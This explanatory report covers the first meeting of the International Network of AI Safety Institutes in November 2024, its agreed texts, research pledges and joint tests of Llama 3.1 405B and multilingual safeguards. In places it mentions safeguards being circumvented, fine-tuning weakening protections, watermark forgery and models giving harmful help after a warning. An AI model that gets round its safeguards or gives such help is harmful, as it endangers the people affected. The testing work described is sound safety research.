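# The first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco, November 2024

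## How the San Francisco meeting came about and who took part

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government technical bodies, from nine countries and the European Union, that study and test advanced AI systems. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, at the invitation of the US Departments of Commerce and State. The members arrived with an agreed mission statement, more than $11 million in pledges for research on AI-generated content, and results from their first joint test, which was of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. Since December 2025 the Network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

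### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that studies and tests the most capable AI systems. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan. They found that all three are technical organisations inside government that work on the safety of advanced AI, leave most other AI policy to other agencies, and have no power to regulate. Most of the institutes' work centres on evaluations, which test how a system behaves and what it could do in areas such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse. The institutes also do research, write technical guidance and connect governments with companies.

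An institute of this kind can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the developer to hold the model back. It also needs the developer's consent to access unreleased models. The EU AI Office is the exception among the Network's members because it enforces the EU's AI Act. It represents the EU at institute meetings because it also has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models.

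The institutes were small. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson put most annual budgets at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. The UK institute had about £50 million a year, far more than any other, according to the same report. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who worried that the institutes neglected matters such as bias, duplicated the work of standards bodies, and were too close to the companies whose models they tested.

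### From Bletchley Park to the invitation

The idea of a national AI safety institute came from Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November, when the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute (US AISI) the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024. The institutes then began to form bilateral ties. The US and UK signed a memorandum in April 2024, the US opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office, and the UK formed partnerships with Canada and France.

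On 21 May 2024, at the second summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They wrote that cooperation "may include" exchanging information about models and their risks, monitoring incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. Nearly every clause is a statement of intent, and the signatories did not set a date for the network or rules for joining it.

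On the day the Seoul summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would help launch the network and bring the institutes together later that year near San Francisco, where the US AISI had recently set up a presence (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

The formal invitation came on 18 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) set the dates, named ten initial members and asked for experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The two secretaries needed this loose wording because some of the ten had no institute. The goal was to start technical work before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In an interview in ABC News' *Biden administration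 to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, Raimondo called the event the "first get-down-to-work meeting" after the two summits.

### Ten members, nine countries

The ten were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS and *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, found that their AI safety bodies differed greatly in the autumn of 2024 and that two of the ten had no institute.

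| Country or bloc | Signed the Seoul Statement | Member of the Network | Body in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | yes | yes | no institute yet |
| Canada | yes | yes | institute announced |
| European Union | yes | yes | EU AI Office |
| France | yes | yes | evaluation programme of two research institutions |
| Germany | yes | only through the EU | – |
| Italy | yes | only through the EU | – |
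| Japan | yes | yes | AI Safety Institute |
| Kenya | no | yes | no institute yet |
| Singapore | yes | yes | Digital Trust Centre |
| South Korea | yes | yes | institute planned |
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | AI Safety Institute |
| United States | yes | yes | AI Safety Institute |

Ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul, as the UK Government correctly stated in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network's membership leaves out Germany and Italy and adds Kenya, which makes ten members, nine countries and the EU. The San Francisco Chronicle mistakenly called it a "10-nation consortium" in a story that Government Technology ran as *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*. Jackson (2024) also counted the EU as a nation in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. TIME gave the right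 number of members but left the EU out of its list.

Kenya came in by way of Washington. In April 2024 Raimondo and her Kenyan counterpart, Eliud Owalo, mentioned "potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*. Kenya did not sign the Seoul Statement, though a day later it joined 26 other countries and the EU in a broader text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). President William Ruto was in Washington on a state visit the day after that. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the visit, the US AISI would work with "Kenya's equivalent Imagine Tech and Action Lab", and Kenya intended to join the growing network of institutes. (Elmgren and Guest still counted Kenya in November among the countries without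 an institute.)

Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, credits Kenya's own diplomacy for its seat. Ruto had appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, Thigo already sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, and Kenya had co-sponsored the first UN resolution on AI. That may well be why Washington wanted Kenya, but the seat itself seems to have come from the talks with the US, since Kenya declared its intention to join almost four months before Raimondo and Blinken published the list. Thigo led the delegation to San Francisco, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* described Kenya as the first and only African country in the group.

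It is less clear why Germany and Italy stayed out. Raimondo and Blinken gave no reason. Neither country was among the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues counted as having an institute or something similar. Kenya and Australia were not on that list either, yet they joined, so the lack of an institute cannot be the whole explanation.

China was also absent. Chinese officials had attended both summits, but they did not sign the Seoul Statement, and the US did not invite China to San Francisco. China also had no national institute, although two of its best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had publicly called for one in July. Elmgren and Guest suggest that China hesitated to create one partly because bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the national role. They also suggest that copying a British and American model would have been awkward for China,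 especially if the US then kept it out of the network anyway.

Raimondo had left open the possibility that individual scientists would attend. She told reporters in September that officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", and that she thought every country should be able to agree on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. At the meeting, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer took a harder tone. In recorded remarks, he urged the US and its allies to ensure that the Chinese Communist Party "does not write the rules of the road". TIME reported his remarks alongside two other events of the same week. A congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning.

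### Advice before the meeting

In the autumn of 2024 the Network had no secretariat, no budget and no procedure for admitting members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) thought it better to regard the Network as a group of separate bodies than as a single organization. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In the weeks before the meeting, both they and CSIS proposed what the members should do.

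CSIS advised the members to finish a few projects well before trying anything broader. It suggested starting with a research agenda and then developing common testing methods, or at least a common understanding of terms such as "red teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Adan and colleagues gave high priority to safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out what it will do as its models reach dangerous levels of capability. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to produce these frameworks, with Paris as the deadline, but there was little agreement on what one had to contain, and Adan and colleagues knew of only three that had appeared. They also wanted the institutes to exchange low-risk material, such as testing software and definitions of an AI incident, and to be more careful with test results that touch on national security.

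Under both papers' proposals, the US and the UK would have led the Network. CSIS argued that leadership should go to those who contribute most, and named the two countries as the likely leaders. It was open about the American interest in this, saying that practices agreed in the Network would mostly affect US companies and that a seat beside the EU AI Office would give Washington a say while the Office drew up codes of practice for those companies. Microsoft, one of the companies concerned, funded the CSIS paper. IAPS proposed a small secretariat with permanent places for the US and the UK and one to three rotating places for other countries.

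IAPS went further on membership and suggested three tiers: core members with established institutes and full votes, associates just starting work on AI safety, and observers. Under this scheme, Kenya and Australia would probably have joined as associates. China, or particular Chinese institutions, could have joined in a lower tier, which would have allowed work on shared risks without giving China a vote. Companies would have been observers at most, and only in working groups that needed their expertise. Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. The information is sensitive, some members have weaker computer security than others, and the Network cannot press companies to cooperate, whereas the US and UK governments can pressure firms in their own territory. CSIS was willing to admit any country that could show a minimum of expertise.

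The members did not adopt tiers before they met. The US AISI became chair, and the delegates left questions of governance, structure and meeting frequency to be discussed in San Francisco.

### At the Golden Gate Club

The delegates met at the Golden Gate Club, an old military officers' club in the Presidio. The hosts had planned a technical working meeting. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the event lists three topics: managing the risks of synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered), testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced systems. Hundreds of people came, including AI developers, academics, civil society leaders and scientists from governments outside the Network. Participants from outside the Network could join only parts of the programme.

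Alongside the meeting, the US announced its own Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, in which the US AISI and agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy would test models for dangers in fields like nuclear security and cyberwarfare. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

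The speeches drew most of the press coverage. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." A few minutes later she assured the companies that the US AISI "is not a regulator" and would not stifle innovation. These statements are hard to reconcile, because her rule requires someone to certify systems and stop releases, and her institute could do neither. That same week, the US and UK institutes had published the results of their first joint test of a model before its release, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic. They found that its safeguards, like those of other models, could "routinely" fail against people trying to get round them, but neither institute had the power to keep the model off the market.

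In September, Raimondo told reporters that "we probably need to move beyond a voluntary system" and that Congress would have to act. In San Francisco, she presented voluntary testing as a way to avoid heavy regulation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said, "We absolutely have to make testing mandatory," but added that "we have to be really careful about how we do it." Fortune (2024) reported that he did not think the models of the time posed much serious danger, because they were "not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough". He worried that developers would have to control agents, which act on their own on a person's behalf, much better than they controlled chatbots, and that autocratic governments would have the means to run huge misinformation campaigns. A law requiring testing would bind his own company. California's governor had vetoed a bill to require some testing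 of the largest models two months earlier.

Hong Yuen Poon, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, said that a "helping-one-another mindset is important", including towards developing countries that may lack the resources to study AI safety themselves (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*, Associated Press).

Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and his campaign platform promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. He had not said what he disliked about the order or what he planned to do with the US AISI, and his transition team did not answer reporters' questions. The institute was vulnerable because NIST had set it up at Biden's direction and Congress had never passed a law establishing it. On 21 October, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a letter asking Congress to authorise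 the institute before the end of the year. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that trade groups were mostly pleased with its voluntary approach.

Several speakers tried to sound reassuring. Raimondo told the audience that dangerous AI was in neither party's interest, and Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, called global collaboration "essential" in a recorded message. Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, was asked whether the US might pull out of the Paris summit and answered only that "everyone will be invited". Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis was more confident, at least about the institute's technical work, and saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on it. Trump's first administration had also issued orders on AI, and Biden's had continued some of them.

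## The texts the members agreed and the research money pledged

### The mission statement

All ten members had agreed on a mission statement before the San Francisco meeting. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes itself as a forum for technical experts. It aims to reach a common technical understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them, so that countries can adopt "interoperable principles and best practices", meaning ones that may differ between countries but still work together. The American hosts wanted these partly for commercial reasons. According to NIST's fact sheet, the US hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

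The members named four areas of work. In research, they plan to study the capabilities and risks of advanced systems with outside scientists and to share the most relevant results. In testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which may involve joint tests and sharing results from domestic tests. Guidance is the vaguest area, and the only example they give is a shared approach to interpreting tests. Such an approach would be useful because two institutes can agree on a model's score but disagree about whether it is alarming. Under inclusion, they plan to share information and technical tools with countries at every level of development.

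The text is not binding. Each of its four items opens with "We plan" and contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Joint tests "may" be part of the work, and the members act "in line with our mandates". A member could keep every result to itself without breaking a promise. The text has no budget, timetable or rules for admitting new members. It also omits the monitoring of AI incidents, which the leaders in Seoul had listed as a possible area of cooperation.

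Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable. The statement comes from institutes and offices, whose directors cannot commit their governments to much, and two of the ten members did not yet have an institute. Three members had also just finished a joint test, which the statement describes only as a possibility.

### The Joint Statement on Risk Assessment

The second, more technical text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The EU AI Office coordinated it with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The statement covers frontier AI, dual-use foundation models, general-purpose models and advanced generative systems. These terms overlap heavily, and the drafters seem to have listed them all so that each member would find its own term. For example, "general-purpose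 AI models" is the term in EU law, and NIST writes guidelines for "dual-use foundation models".

The members committed to building a shared scientific basis for risk assessment, under which assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

An actionable assessment leads directly to a decision about precautions. The members suggest measuring risk against criteria such as thresholds, and they write that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance". Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help an unskilled person break into computer networks. Before testing, the institute and the developer agree to tolerate a model that completes up to 10 of 100 practice break-ins. If it completes more, the developer will release it only to vetted security firms. The model completes 23, so the developer restricts the release as agreed.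 If they had waited for the result before setting the limit, a developer with a launch date would have had a reason to call 23 acceptable.

The numbers in this example are invented. The members set no thresholds and did not say who should set them. The safety frameworks that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul also rely on thresholds. The members suggested that assessors choose which risks to examine first by ranking them on severity, likelihood and how well society could withstand the harm.

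To be transparent, an assessor should disclose methods and results as far as possible. To make the assessment reproducible, the assessor should document it well enough for an independent evaluator to repeat it and check the result. The members allow exceptions to both requirements for safety, privacy and commercial secrecy, and these could easily apply so often that the requirements have little effect. In the example above, an outside evaluator would need the 100 practice break-ins, but if the institute published them, developers could train their models on them and attackers could study them. The evaluator would also need access to the model, which the developer would have to grant.

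A comprehensive assessment should use several methods and connect test results to harm in the real world. A model harms nobody by completing 23 practice break-ins, so the assessor has to estimate what would happen if the model reached ordinary users and if people adopted it on a large scale. The members want these estimates to be falsifiable and balanced, with some account of the good the system might do.

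"Multistakeholder" means that computer scientists should work with specialists in the risk concerned, including social scientists, and consider the views of companies, civil society and the people the system may affect. They should do this both when producing the results and when interpreting them.

The iterative aspect means that assessors should repeat their work at regular intervals during development, before release and after it. Once a model is in use, they should watch for misuse and for problems when it interacts with other systems, and use what they learn in the next assessment.

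The members agreed in the introduction that each stays free to assess risks in its own way and to weigh them against benefits for itself, within domestic and international frameworks. The EU could hardly have signed without such a provision, since its AI Office has a law to enforce. But it also allows two members to assess the same model by the same method, find the same risk and disagree about whether to accept it. The six aspects can, at most, make the members' methods of assessment more alike.

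### More than $11 million

The members chose AI-generated content as the subject of their first joint research agenda, and NIST announced "more than $11 million" in pledges to support it. The fact sheet has six entries, given here in millions of US dollars.

| Funder | Pledge | Counting one year | Counting all four Korean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 3.8 for one fiscal year | 3.80 | 3.80 |
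| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | 1.42 a year, no end date | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| South Korea | 1.8 a year for four years | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| Knight Foundation | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 for 2025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 11.27 | 16.67 |

The headline figure therefore fits the $11.27 million total for one year of each pledge. Counting all four years of Korea's pledge raises the total to $16.67 million, and each additional year of Australian money would add to it. Only three of the ten members pledged money. Private funders promised $4.25 million of the $11.27 million.

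The largest entry for a single year was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, which designated it broadly for "capacity building, research, and deployment of safe and responsible AI" in partner countries. This could include research on synthetic content, among other things, but USAID did not give a figure for it. The amount for synthetic content may well have been under $11 million from the start.

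### What became of the pledges

On 20 January 2025, two months after the meeting, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign assistance, and his administration dismantled USAID during the review that followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* cites an agency employee as saying that the government had cancelled contracts for detecting tuberculosis from the sound of coughs and for predicting famine. It had also cancelled a programme with Mozilla to teach "responsible computing" in Kenya, South Africa and other countries, which put $1.8 million of federal money at risk. The Mozilla programme resembles the capacity building in the pledge, though it may have drawn on other funds. There seems to be no public record that USAID spent any of the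 $3.8 million on synthetic content, and given the dates, the agency probably never paid out most of it. One year of the remaining pledges comes to $7.47 million.

South Korea's money looks more certain, at least for the first year. On 27 November 2024, Kim Myung-joo, the director of the new Korean institute, told reporters that the country had already budgeted for measures against deepfakes in 2025 and that his institute would run safety evaluations on them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. If he meant the same money, the government had budgeted for it before the pledge or within days of it, so the San Francisco meeting may have changed little. The institute then had eight people, on loan from its parent organisation. Deepfakes stayed on the government's agenda. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister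 Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute* reported that the science minister visited the institute in October 2025 amid a surge in deepfake crime. There seems to be no public account of how much of the $1.8 million a year South Korea has spent.

Australia's pledge is similar. A month after the meeting, CSIRO and the University of Adelaide announced a joint centre for responsible AI, with misinformation as one of its four initial themes. According to CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future*, researchers there would develop ways to attribute trusted sources to AI-generated content. This research fits the purpose of the pledge, but it is unclear whether the pledged money paid for it.

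The best records are from the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, which opened a call for proposals in December 2024. The fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) is mostly about AI agents, but one of its five topics was the authentication of synthetic media. Applicants could ask for up to $500,000 to test whether watermarks and similar marks withstand attempts to remove or forge them. The fund's manager, the Meridian Institute, announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, took over the fund.

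The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* dates the results to 11 December 2025. Eleven projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million in total. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects that include monitors for scheming AI agents, detectors for engineered proteins and studies of AI in cyberattacks. None of the titles mentions synthetic content, watermarks or media authentication. Judging by the titles, the pledge produced little research on synthetic content. The fund could still argue that it kept its word, because it had described its $1 million as support for safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI systems, which would cover nearly anything on the list.

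The Knight Foundation made the largest private pledge, $3 million, and the Omidyar Network pledged $250,000. There seems to be no public record of either making grants under the agenda, though either may have funded such research without labelling it that way.

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs a programme for Canada's AI safety institute, later gave $700,000 to a two-year project on protecting courts from synthetic content (CIFAR, 2025). The team is to develop and deploy open-source tools. The grant was not on the 2024 list, but it is the clearest later example of a member's money going to work on synthetic content.

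### The techniques and the American guidance

To accompany the meeting, the US AISI released the final version of its first guidance on synthetic content, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024). Its recommendations are voluntary. The report mainly surveys digital content transparency, the techniques that show where content came from and how people or programs have changed it. NIST sorts these techniques into two groups.

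Provenance tracking records the origin of content when someone makes or edits it. A developer can put a watermark into the content, for instance by slightly changing the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text. The developer can also attach metadata, which is information that travels alongside the content, and sign it cryptographically so that others can check it. A hidden watermark is more likely than metadata to survive as an image passes from one platform to the next, but metadata can carry much more detail.

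Detectors examine finished content. They may look for a watermark or metadata or, if there is neither, for statistical traces that AI tools leave.

The guidance also has a chapter on sexual images of children and on intimate images of real people made without their consent. Knowing that such an image is synthetic does not undo the harm, so NIST looks at prevention. Developers can filter training data, users' requests and the images a model produces. Platforms can store digital fingerprints of confirmed images to recognise copies.

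NIST wrote that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It also warned that transparency can mislead people. A genuine photograph with an accurate record of its origin may still deceive them if someone posts it with a false caption, and the record may even make them trust the caption more.

### From outline to research agenda

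The Network's agenda began as an American project. In October 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* called on funders and scholars to support work on weak watermarks, gaps in authentication and the effects of synthetic content on public trust. In November, the members outlined three priorities: examining how secure and robust existing transparency techniques are, exploring new ones, and developing safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content.

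The full version came out on 14 July 2025, as the Network's directors met in Vancouver alongside a large machine-learning conference, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia and Canada had led the work, and every member except the US is on the list of supporters. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) is not binding either, and members choose their own priorities. It is organised around four questions:

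1. How can researchers evaluate and improve the safeguards built into AI models?
2. How can they evaluate the transparency techniques already in use?
3. How is synthetic content spreading, how do people use the transparency techniques, and what do both do to society?
4. Which technical or other approaches could improve these techniques?

The third question is the main addition to the November 2024 outline, which encouraged social research but did not make it a separate priority.

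The members' main worry about safeguards is that they are too easy to remove. Fine-tuning, in which a user trains a finished model further for a particular job, can weaken the model's safeguards even when the changes are small and look harmless. Models that accept several kinds of input pose another problem, because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together produce a harmful result. Companies with large resources do much of the work on safeguards, and the members want independent academics to do more of it.

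The members give a mixed account of watermarking. Even the strongest watermarks can fail against a determined attacker, and existing text watermarks do not survive translation. An attacker may also forge a watermark, which could make a real recording look fake. Still, the members cite researchers who think watermarks are worth having against less skilled adversaries. This seems reasonable, since many people who pass on a fake will not bother to remove the watermark. But if nobody can remove a watermark, others may be able to use it to track the person who made the content.

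The members found that the field lacked realistic, standard tests for any of this. They asked for benchmarks that measure how well watermarks in images, audio, video and text withstand removal, tampering and forgery. The AI Safety Fund had invited almost exactly this work in December 2024, but no project title on its list of grantees suggests that it paid for any.

The members are most critical of detectors that work without a watermark, which they call unreliable in many everyday situations, such as when a teacher has to decide whether a student wrote an essay. These detectors usually return a probability, which a layperson may not know how to read. Most research on detecting synthetic text has dealt with English or a few other well-documented languages. Even in English, early research suggests that detectors are more likely to flag essays by people who learned it as a second language. The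 members therefore want better detection across languages, and studies of how fact-checkers and journalists use these tools alongside their own judgement.

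## The joint test of Llama 3.1 405B

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the Network's first joint test, with input from the other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta had released openly, so they did not need to negotiate access. They wanted to see whether separate institutes get the same score when they give the same model the same test, and what causes any differences.

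The joint test used three public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. They used both anyway because they were studying the testing method, not the model's safety. Easy tests may even suit this purpose, since an unusually low score from a strong model suggests a fault in the testing.

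Technical staff from the three institutes met weekly and wrote down their settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers. They ran the tests on two software platforms, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to see how well the two could work together.

The pilot was separate from the US and UK test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose results were published the same week. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers what the new model could do in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held. The two institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They ran different tests. On the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, the new model solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%, a difference of one challenge. On the easier challenges in the UK's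 own set, the new model led by 36% to 29%. These figures alone don't show whether the results differ because of the challenges, the methods or chance. The institutes in the pilot used the same questions, which removed the first of these explanations.

### An error on GSM8K

All three institutes used eight-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains eight solved problems before the one the model has to solve. They also used chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A program then has to find the final answer in that text and compare it with the answer key, a step called output parsing. The tester also sets a token limit, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write.

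Both of these can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at $3 each. The model first works out that she sold 42 loaves, then that she took $126. If the token limit cuts it off after the first step, the program may record 42 as the answer. If the model finishes with "$126.00" and the program accepts only "126", the program may mark a correct answer wrong.

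| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, chain of thought, detailed instructions |
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |

Singapore's first score was 89.9%, 6.5 points below the US score, although the two institutes had used the same eight examples. The three teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, a gain of about 83 right answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The institutes did not publish how much of the gain came from parsing and how much from the token limit.

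If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had little reason to doubt 89.9%, a believable score for a good model. This is probably the best argument for joint testing from the pilot, though comparing results would not reveal a mistake all three institutes made.

Testers can also introduce differences unintentionally. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a ready-made version of the benchmark for the UK's platform, now uses ten worked examples by default, so anyone who doesn't change that setting will run a slightly different test from the pilot's.

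### A choice on SQuAD2.0

The institutes used the SQuAD2.0 benchmark to see how often Llama would make up an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced the benchmark, which adds more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to an older reading test. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look like answerable ones. A strong system of the time scored 86% on the old version but 66% on the new one, because it guessed where it should have declined to answer.

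The F1 score gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "San Francisco" and the model writes "in San Francisco, California", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is about 0.67. On an unanswerable question, the model gets full credit for declining and nothing for any other answer. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

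This time the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US used chain of thought, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt, and got 82.7. Some of this 9.4-point range may come from answer length rather than reading comprehension. A full-sentence answer loses precision even when it is correct, and examples or strict instructions can make the model's answers shorter. The US prompt differed from the UK's in both its use of chain of thought and its instructions, so the scores do not show which helped more.

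Singapore's 89.9% on GSM8K was wrong because the program had failed to record what the model could do under the agreed conditions. But all three SQuAD2.0 scores can be correct, since each describes the model under a different prompt. The UK's figure shows how the model performs for a user who types a plain question, and the American figure shows what it can do with careful prompting. A reader who sees only "Llama 3.1 405B scores 82.7 on SQuAD2.0" cannot tell which of these was measured. The members' solution was to document such choices and report the range of scores across different prompts.

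### What the margins cover

The US and UK gave margins with their scores but did not say what "±" meant. It is almost certainly one standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the benchmark contained a different sample of similar questions. For a share of correct answers p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, this gives 0.5 points for the US score and 0.6 for the UK's, matching the published margins. The UK's software usually reports one standard error next to accuracy and offers a 95% interval as a separate option, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*.

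A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 95.4 to 97.4 for the US and 93.6 to 96.0 for the UK. The remaining gap of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error, so chance could just barely explain it. The UK also seems to have used a different set of eight examples, which may account for some of the gap.

Singapore's original 6.5-point gap was more than six standard errors wide, and the gap between the US and the UK on SQuAD2.0 was almost nineteen standard errors. The margins did not account for the causes of either gap, because they cover only the chance variation in which questions are in the benchmark. A parsing mistake or a weak prompt affects the whole run, so adding more questions would only have made the wrong score look more precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, published the same month, Miller (2024) urged researchers to report statistical uncertainty routinely. The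 pilot illustrates why they need to do that and also check the method.

### Fourteen languages and one institute

Only the US ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes published no scores for this part.

The US had given the model worked examples of reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. To answer in Yoruba, the model therefore had to follow an English example as well as understand the question, which may explain some of the gap. In a virtual discussion of the results, the members suggested writing examples in each language with the help of native speakers. No second institute ran the test, so there was no other score that might have exposed a mistake like Singapore's.

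For future tests, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes proposed registering methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. If the three teams had fixed the token limit and the parsing rules before they started, they could have avoided much of the debugging. Registration would also stop a tester from trying ten prompts and reporting only the best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since called preregistration best practice, and recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and tune prompts on separate data.

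### The second exercise: ten languages and an AI judge

The members applied part of this advice within three months. They reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) that they had agreed on all prompting for a set of hacking tests before they began, which shortened the review afterwards.

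The main part of the exercise examined the language problem from the pilot. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which the members first released in June 2025. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They translated these into up to nine other languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, as did people who knew the language.

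Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by at most about 10 to 15 points. Privacy was an exception, since both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

The comparison of judges is more useful for future testing. In six of the ten languages, the AI judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of replies. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. Japanese had the highest rate in the full results despite having plenty of training data, although in February the members had stressed disagreements in languages with little, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that relied on the AI judge could therefore get misleading results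 even in a major language.
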